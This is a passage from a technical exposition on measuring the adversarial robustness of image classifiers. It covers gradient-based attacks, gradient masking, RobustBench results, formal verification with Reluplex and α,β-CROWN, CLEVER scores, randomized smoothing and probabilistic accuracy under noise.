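where ∇g is the gradient of g and ‖∇g‖ is its L2 norm. Suppose g(x) = 2 and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The step is then (−0.24, −0.32), with length 2/5 = 0.4. DeepFool does this calculation for every rival label and takes the shortest step. Since real networks are only piecewise linear, the step may not reach the boundary, so the attack recalculates the gradients at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Unlike the linear program of 2016, it can leave the region around x and correct its course as it goes. But it stops at the first changed prediction and makes no attempt to find a closer one.

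Later minimum-norm attacks try to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty for failing to change the label, and repeats the search with different weights. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) steps to an estimated boundary as DeepFool does, but pulls each step back towards the original input x. FMN (fast minimum-norm) takes gradient steps inside a ball around x, which it shrinks when the label has changed and enlarges when it hasn't.

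**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** is the standard fixed-budget attack. For the L∞ norm, it repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε)

Here L is the loss for the true label, α is the step size, and "clip" returns any coordinate outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. A second clip keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a step that increases a coordinate's perturbation from 7/255 would take it to 9/255, and clipping returns it to 8/255. The signed-gradient attack makes one such update from δ = 0, with α = ε. PGD recalculates the gradient after every small step, so it can follow a curved loss surface.

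Fixed-budget attacks can also find distances if they are rerun at different radii, as Cinà and colleagues do. For L∞, they start at 1/255 and double the radius after each failure or halve it after each success. Once they have a radius at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds, they repeatedly test the midpoint between the two.

### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can fail even when adversarial examples exist, because the gradient at x gives no usable direction towards them. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscation.

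Simple arithmetic can make an attack fail. If both scores of a two-label network are multiplied by 100, no prediction changes, so ρ(x) stays the same for every input. The usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the true label's lead over the other label, and its slope shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−m) when m is large. A lead of 10 becomes 1,000, and e^(−1000) is so small that it rounds to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. PGD chooses its steps using the sign of the gradient, which is now zero, so it never moves from its starting point and the network wrongly appears perfectly robust at this input.

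One remedy is to use the difference of logits ratio (DLR) as the loss. It divides the true label's lead by another difference between scores, so a constant multiplier cancels out. Cinà and colleagues compared two implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On ImageNet networks, the one using DLR achieved 97% of the best attainable result for L∞, and the one using cross-entropy achieved 39.1%. They cite the loss as one difference between the implementations, but they didn't isolate its effect.

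Other defences mask gradients through their design. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations survive, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts how the network behaves nearby. Random operations inside a network also make gradients unreliable, because the gradient changes from one run to the next.

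Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict the defences they accept in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers. A network must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences outside these limits, except for some that come with proofs, often obstruct gradient-based attacks without substantially improving robustness.

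A standard test is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks: two versions of APGD with different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which searches by random trial and doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The attacks have different weaknesses, so a defence that defeats one may not defeat the others.

Several published defences did badly on it. On the RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020, k-Winners-Take-All has a robust accuracy of 18.50% on CIFAR-10. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a defence from a 2020 conference paper, had 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy, and ClusTR had 91.03% and 0.00%. (Some failed defences did no better under random noise.) These figures alone don't show that masking was the cause in each case, because a network can also overfit to a weak attack during training, as the fine-tuned LeNet did.

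Running an attack with an unlimited radius can reveal a broken evaluation. The attack should succeed on every correctly classified image, since it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship. If it fails on some images, the attack is flawed or was applied incorrectly. Cinà and colleagues tested one implementation of a minimum-norm attack, from the Foolbox library, that succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under these conditions.

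### How much depends on the attack

Even among strong attacks, the choice of attack can change a network's measured accuracy by several percentage points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% for a CIFAR-10 network, and Croce and colleagues report 53.42% for the same network under AutoAttack.

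The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies between networks, so the choice of attack can also change their ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares the two attacks on ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images and an L∞ radius of 4/255. For eleven of these networks, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. One WideResNet is more accurate than XCiT-S12 under PGD (48.4% against 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% against 43.1%).

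Cinà and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons, testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and some of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes to compute scores and backward passes to compute gradients. They took the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and used these distances to plot robust accuracy against ε. An attack scores 100% if its curve coincides with this one and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples in the relevant range.

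For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, both leading versions of APGD scored about 97.5%. The signed-gradient attack scored 62.9%, and Foolbox's version of DeepFool scored 46.8%. For L2, APGD and the minimum-norm attack DDN both scored 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. A fixed-budget attack like APGD, rerun at several radii, can therefore match attacks designed to minimise distance. Almost all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its size doesn't determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

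Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently, so the attack's name isn't enough to identify what someone ran. For the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in another library scored about 26%. The second version starts from five random points by default, instead of one, and used up its queries before it could try smaller radii. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

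No single attack scored 100%, which is a reason to combine them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine minimum-norm attacks and choose how many queries to give each one. They compared these combinations with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they hadn't used to build them. For L2, their combination was at least as good as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For L∞, it was at least as good on 10.

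These scores are all relative to the pool of attacks, so if every attack in the pool misses the same nearby example, the best of them still scores highly. Removing an attack can never lower a network's measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB from its evaluation on the grounds that it is much less effective than the other attacks. The omission probably doesn't affect the results for the networks concerned, but if it does, it raises their measured robust accuracy.

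### The RobustBench standings

As of May 2026, RobustBench's list of available networks had these leaders for L∞ perturbations:

| Dataset and radius | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 figure in late 2020 was 65.87%, so the record had risen by about eight points. The newest networks on either list date from 2024, and there may be better ones that nobody has submitted. The top networks are well above the average. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench and 46.69% for 30 ImageNet networks.

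A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that at least 26.29% of the test images fail. The network misclassifies 6.32% before any perturbation. It classifies about another 20% correctly at first, but an attack finds a perturbation within the ball that changes the label. The attacks found no adversarial examples for the remaining 73.71%, but only a proof could show that none exist.

Such figures are provisional, as the second-placed network on the CIFAR-10 list shows. Bunzel names this network, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, just below the leader. RobustBench probably reports the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved against each network, including adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one specific defence. If so, a stronger attack lowered MeanSparse's score by about two points and moved it out of first place.

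*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises AutoAttack because, at a radius of 8/255, it changes images so much that even simple detection algorithms recognise nearly all of them as manipulated. Most of these attacks would therefore fail against a system with such a detector, which matters when estimating the risk to a deployed system. Detection doesn't affect the upper bound on ρ(x), because the network's prediction changes whether or not the image is detected.

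The order of the list also depends on the fixed radius. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at values of ε other than RobustBench's standard ones, nearly every defence changed rank. Under L2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

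## Proving lower bounds

However many attacks fail on an image, the next one may succeed. Only a proof can rule that out. A certified radius is a distance r from x within which someone has proved that the prediction cannot change. The nearest changed prediction is then at least r away, so a proof and an attack together bracket the pointwise robustness:

r ≤ ρ(x) ≤ ρ̂(x)

If a proof covers a radius of 3 pixel levels and an attack finds a changed prediction at 5, then ρ(x) is between 3 and 5. A better proof or attack narrows this range. A small certified radius is weak evidence of fragility, because the proof method may be too weak to certify a larger one, just as a large attack distance is weak evidence of robustness.

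Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It can't exceed robust accuracy, which can't exceed accuracy under attack.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of certification. An exact method determines whether the prediction changes anywhere in a given ball around the input. A conservative method either proves that the prediction is constant throughout the ball or reaches no conclusion, and it may reach none even when the prediction is constant. Conservative methods need much less computation.

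### Why exact proofs are hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can find such an input, or show that none exists, in polynomial time for every network.

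The proof translates a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause at once. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
2. Each clause becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are its three terms. This takes one ReLU and equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
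3. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, it reaches n only if every clause is true.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs extra ReLUs to exclude these. (The paper's formula for this step also allows 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero works, because on the interval from 0 to 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1.) A fast algorithm for answering every such question about networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

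This result is about the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to check. Checking is hard because ReLU states can combine in so many ways. Bastani and colleagues searched only one of these combinations with their linear program.

### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 GB. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs is infeasible.

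The Reluplex algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a solution. It repairs inconsistencies as it finds them, and splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, only if it has had to repair the same ReLU five times. It also keeps track of the range of each ReLU's input. If the whole range is positive, the ReLU is always on and needs no split. Often, after the algorithm had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

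Most of the properties they checked concern whole regions of input space, not balls around single inputs. For all 42 networks tested, they proved that two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead never produce "clear of conflict". Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on 4. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours. One check found an input for which a network's advice was inconsistent with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

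They also measured pointwise robustness for five inputs to one network, by checking at several L∞ radii whether the advisory could change. For two, they proved that it could not change within 0.025 and found a change within 0.05, so ρ(x) is between those values. For the other three, they proved that the advisory could not change within 0.1, the largest radius they tried. The running time grew steeply with the radius. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

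### From interval bounds to branch-and-bound

Conservative methods avoid the case-by-case search by computing a lower bound on the network's margin, the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival. If the bound is positive throughout the ball, the rival can't win anywhere in it. Take a network with two inputs, two labels and the margin

m(x) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂) − 1

where relu is the function that each ReLU computes. At x = (1, 0), the margin is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

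**Interval bounds** track only the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. In the L∞ ball of radius ε, x₁ is at least 1 − ε and x₂ is between −ε and ε. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are therefore at least 1 − 2ε, and the margin is at least 2(1 − 2ε) − 1 = 1 − 4ε. This is positive for ε below 0.25, so interval bounds certify every such radius.

The true L∞ distance is 0.5, twice as large. The first ReLU's input is smallest when x₂ = ε, and the second's is smallest when x₂ = −ε. x₂ can't take both values at once, but interval bounds treat the two inputs as if they varied independently. As long as both ReLUs are on, x₂ cancels out and the margin is 2x₁ − 1. Its minimum is 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.5.

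**Linear relaxation** keeps that information by bounding each ReLU with a linear function of its input instead of two constants. For ε below 0.5, both ReLUs in the example are certainly on, so each output equals its input. Replacing the outputs with their inputs in the margin gives 2x₁ − 1, which certifies every radius up to the true distance.

The method loses precision when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive. If the input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

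αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a margin is relu(z) − 0.5z + 0.25, with z between −1 and 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the lower bound on the margin is −0.25 and the proof fails. With α = 0.5, the terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.25, which is exact.

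**Branch-and-bound** deals with the imprecision that remains. Take the same two ReLUs with a new margin, 2.5 − relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂), and ask whether it stays positive within an L∞ distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both ReLU inputs now range from −2 to 2. The smallest margin in the ball is 0.5, but neither of the simpler methods can prove that it is positive:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
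|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, first ReLU off | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, first ReLU on | −0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, first ReLU on, second off | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, both ReLUs on | 0.5 |

A negative bound doesn't settle whether the ball is safe, so the method splits the ball according to whether the first ReLU is on or off. The "off" part is then safe, but the "on" part is undecided until it is split on the second ReLU. Three cases therefore cover the whole ball, instead of the four possible combinations. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, the search is feasible only because it can stop early in cases like this. Given enough time, the method is exact, because the network is linear once the state of every ReLU is fixed.

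The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques. It tunes the slopes α to make the bounds as tight as possible, and its β technique incorporates each split's conditions into the bounds. It also runs on GPUs.

### Which networks verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN took first place in the most recent edition of an annual contest between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. A year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, there were 8 teams and 25 sets. The 2026 problems included these networks:

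| Network | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten properties of aircraft advisories, 116 seconds each |
| Two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | L∞ radius 1/255, 100 seconds per image |
| Two residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Image robustness, 100 seconds per image |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Image robustness, 100 seconds per image |
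| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 pixel values |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and proofs don't necessarily succeed reliably at those sizes. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a proof about one altered pixel in a huge network may be easier than a proof about every pixel in a small one. The two transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers each, because their designers shrank them to make verification possible.

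Certified accuracy on a full test set is more informative. For one set of problems, Kaulen trained image classifiers with certified training, which makes networks more robust and easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the share of images that timed out to the certified accuracy. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, assuming that every other image was decided.

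| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
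| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may just be harder to verify, so these figures don't show which of the two networks is more robust. At 8/255, the bounds determine robust accuracy to within 1.5 points.

The certified accuracy of 35.49% is also low, about half the 73.71% accuracy under attack of the leading network on RobustBench at this radius. The two figures bound the robust accuracy of different networks, the first from below and the second from above, so their difference doesn't measure how much attacks overestimate robustness. Much of the difference reflects the accuracy lost in making a network certifiable. The certified network classifies only 57.19% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench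 leader.

A verifier's results also depend on how a network represents its function. Relusplitter, a tool used to generate another set of verification problems, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose state is uncertain. Every ρ(x) stays the same, but the proofs become harder, so a verifier with a time limit may certify less.

### Errors in the proofs themselves

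A certified radius can be wrong if the program that computed it makes errors. Verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Katz and colleagues warned that they couldn't guarantee their results were sound because of this. In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly.

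Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples. The organisers can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such quick test for a claim that none exists. If another tool finds a valid counterexample, the false proof is exposed and the tool that gave it loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. Otherwise, the error goes unnoticed. To help catch such errors, one set of problems encodes logical formulas with known answers, and another contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. These checks matter more as the tools become more complex. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was written with an AI coding assistant over two months.

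### CLEVER: estimating a lower bound

For networks too large to verify, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER. It starts from a valid lower bound. If the margin at x is g(x) and its slope nowhere exceeds L, the margin can't reach zero within a distance of g(x)/L. With a margin of 2 and a maximum slope of 5, the nearest change is at least 0.4 away. (For L2 distances, the slope is the Euclidean length of the gradient. For L∞ distances, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.)

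DeepFool also divides the margin by a slope, but it uses the slope at a single point, so it only estimates where the boundary is. The bound must use the steepest slope anywhere in a ball of some radius R around x, and it cannot certify a distance greater than R. In the first two-ReLU example, the margin is 1 and the steepest slope is 2, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the true distance.

Finding the steepest slope of a large network is itself a very hard problem, so Weng and colleagues estimate it:

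1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the slope at each and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is one of the three families of distributions that the largest value of a big sample can follow, and the only one of them with a finite upper end in every case.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as L and divide the margin by it. If the result is larger than R, report R.

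The third step tries to correct the estimated slope, because the steepest sampled point is rarely the steepest point in the ball. Without a correction, the slope would tend to be too low and the score too high.

The score is an estimate, not a proof. If an attack finds a change at a smaller distance than the score, the score is not a lower bound for that image. This happened in Weng and colleagues' own tests. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the L2 score exceeded the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label. They note that the excess was fairly small. But on a small CIFAR-10 network, with the second-ranked label as the target, the average score was 0.599, and the attack found changes at an average distance of 0.262.

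Gradient masking can make the overestimate far worse. Suppose a network has a single input u, and its margin is 1 up to u = 0.1, falls to −1 over the next billionth, and is flat after that. Two ReLUs are enough to build this network. At u = 0, the nearest changed prediction is about 0.1 away. With R = 5, the value that Weng and colleagues used, the chance that any of the 512,000 sampled points lands on the drop is about 1 in 20,000. If none does, every sampled slope is zero and the score is 5, fifty times the true distance. Although CLEVER doesn't depend on any attack, it uses gradients, so its random sampling can miss the same steep regions that PGD misses.

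Some kinds of masking don't have this effect. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 can stop PGD from moving, but it multiplies the margin and the slope equally, so CLEVER stays the same.

### Randomized smoothing

Another approach is to build a new classifier that is easier to certify. Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f, such as a large neural network, and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g considers copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the label that f gives most often. If that label has a probability of at least pA, and pA is more than one half, then g returns the same label everywhere within an L2 distance of

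R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof considers the worst possible f. Suppose that f gives the winning label to 99% of the noisy copies of x, and an opponent shifts x and the whole cloud of noisy copies by some perturbation δ. Among all classifiers that fit the 99% figure, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(0.99) from x. The original label keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches this boundary, where half the copies are on each side and the vote is tied. With σ = 0.5, for example, the label still has at least about 91% of the votes after a shift of 0.5.

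Since a classifier with this flat boundary is possible, nobody can certify a larger radius from pA alone. Earlier guarantees were looser. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the top two labels, the formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives a radius of about 0.95.

**Estimating the vote.** No one can compute a label's exact share of the vote for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count its votes. From this count they calculate pA, a lower confidence bound that is below the true probability with 99.9% confidence. If the network gives 99,000 of the 100,000 copies the winning label, pA is about 0.989 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.145. If pA is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

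The number of samples limits the radius, even if f never makes a mistake. When all n copies get the same label and the permitted error rate is α, the lower confidence bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, and the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. The radius grows very slowly with more samples. A radius of 4σ would take about 220,000 copies, all with the same label, and 5σ would take about 24 million.

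The certified radius is a lower bound on ρ(x) for the smoothed classifier g, not for the underlying network f. Suppose f mislabels a ball of radius 0.001 centred 0.01 away from an image x. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 practically never lands in that ball, so the vote and the certified radius are unaffected, but ρ(x) for f is less than 0.01. A radius of 1.16 certified by smoothing therefore gives no guarantee if f is deployed on its own.

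The guarantee is also statistical. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to ten in 10,000 could be wrong on average. Even when a certificate is correct, g's prediction may be stable but wrong, because the theorem doesn't require the winning label to be the true one.

**Accuracy and cost.** The method makes no assumptions about the structure of f, so it works for networks far too large for exact verification. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described it as the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet images. They trained f on noisy images, since a network that has seen only clean ones may not recognise noisy copies at all, and certified 500 test images:

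| L2 radius | Clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy | Best σ for that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger radii possible, but it also hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. An L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixel values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 by 8.

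Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without certifying needs fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An opponent can also cause abstentions. No perturbation within the certified radius can change the winning class, but one close to the edge may leave that class with barely more than half the votes, so that the classifier usually abstains.

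## Accuracy under noise and the chance of failure around one input

Randomized smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image to certify a distance. Classifying the same copies also gives an estimate of the failure probability p(x), which is the probability that the network misclassifies a noisy copy of the image x. Accuracy under noise is one minus the average of p(x) over all inputs.

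The simplest estimate takes one noisy copy of each test image and counts the correct predictions. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. Taking more copies of each image helps only up to a point. With N images and m copies of each, the variance of the estimate is

Var[p(x)]/N + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/(Nm)

The first term comes from the choice of test images, and only more images can reduce it. The second comes from the random noise and shrinks as m grows.

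### Corruption benchmarks

Gaussian noise represents few of the disturbances that affect camera images. For example, adding 0.1 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image brightens it. This change has an L2 norm of 5.54, the same as typical Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. But the noise practically never brightens an image this way, because that would be a deviation of 55 standard deviations in one direction. High accuracy under Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence that a network can handle brighter images.

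ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, tests a wider range of disturbances. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet pictures, each at five levels of severity:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Ford and colleagues found that results on this benchmark can depend heavily on the file format. An Inception-v3 network that they had trained on images with Gaussian noise scored 57% when they added the most severe Gaussian noise to the test images in memory. It scored 10% on the benchmark's released files, which contain the same corruption but are compressed as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

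The table shows the accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Noise added in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training with noise appears to raise accuracy by 27 points in one version of the test and by 4 in the other. The network had probably adapted to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression changes that pattern. An accuracy measured under noise therefore applies only to the exact distribution tested, including any processing of the image after the noise is added. Two papers' ImageNet-C scores are comparable only if both used the same version.

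Mean accuracy over several corruptions can also rise while accuracy on one of them falls. When Ford and colleagues applied corruptions in memory, noise training raised the network's mean accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6% over the corruptions they could run, but lowered its accuracy on images with fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

### Two models with the same average

Averaging over inputs also removes information about how failures are distributed among them. Suppose model A fails on every noisy copy of 1% of the inputs and never fails on the rest, while model B fails on 1% of the noisy copies of every input. Both have 99% accuracy under noise. After a failure, trying the same input again with fresh noise almost always works with B but never with A.

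With one noisy copy of each image, models A and B each get about 100 of 10,000 copies wrong, so their error counts are about the same. Adding a second copy of each image distinguishes them, because A gets both copies wrong for about 100 images and B for about one.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure that separates such models, called probabilistic accuracy. It is the share of inputs with p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a chosen tolerance. At τ = 0.005, it is 99% for A and 0% for B. At τ = 0.01, it is still 99% for A but 100% for B, so the ranking depends on the tolerance.

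A plot of probabilistic accuracy against τ shows the whole distribution of p(x), just as the curve of AF(ε) shows the distribution of ρ(x). The area under this plot from τ = 0 to τ = 1 equals the accuracy under noise. A's curve is flat at 99%, while B's is zero up to τ = 0.01 and 100% from there on. The area under each curve is 0.99.

Rankings change with τ for real networks too. Robey and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise in the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, using 100 noisy copies of each image. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack.

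| Training | Accuracy under noise | Probabilistic accuracy, τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.31% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.77% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The ordinary network scores seven points higher than the adversarially trained one on average, but three points lower at τ = 0.01. The adversarially trained network resembles model A. Its average and its score at τ = 0.01 imply that the images exceeding this tolerance fail on at least 85% of their noisy copies. For the ordinary network, the figure is at most 42%, so many of its images fail only some of the time.

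The third network has the highest figures under noise at every tolerance but the lowest accuracy under attack. Results under noise, even at a seemingly strict tolerance of 1%, are therefore weak evidence of robustness to chosen perturbations.

The figures at τ = 0.01 are also rough for individual images. With 100 copies, an image passes if at most one of them fails. An image with p(x) = 0.02, twice the tolerance, still passes about 40% of the time.

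### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a network correctly classifies all n noisy copies of an image. The natural estimate of the failure probability p(x) is then zero, and the usual formula for its standard error also gives zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. A better approach is to find how large p(x) could be before n correct classifications in a row would be surprising.

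If each noisy copy of x fails with probability p(x), the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p(x))ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p(x) gives approximately ln(20)/n, or about 3/n, which is the 95% confidence upper bound on p(x) when none of the n copies fails. After 10,000 copies without a failure, we can only say with 95% confidence that p(x) is below about 0.0003. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million copies of a single image, again without a failure.

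When some copies do fail, an exact binomial test generalises this calculation. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use it to decide whether p(x) is at most τ. If k of the n copies fail, they compute the chance of seeing k or fewer failures when the true probability is exactly τ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of n. If this chance is below a chosen significance level, such as 0.05, Mu and Lim conclude that the image meets the tolerance. With k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − τ)ⁿ. They prefer the exact test to common approximations, which can be misleading when samples are small or p(x) is close to zero.

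Estimating a small p(x) takes even more samples than bounding it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/p. A standard error of 10% of the true value takes about 100/p samples, which is 100 million if p is one in a million.

### Multi-level splitting

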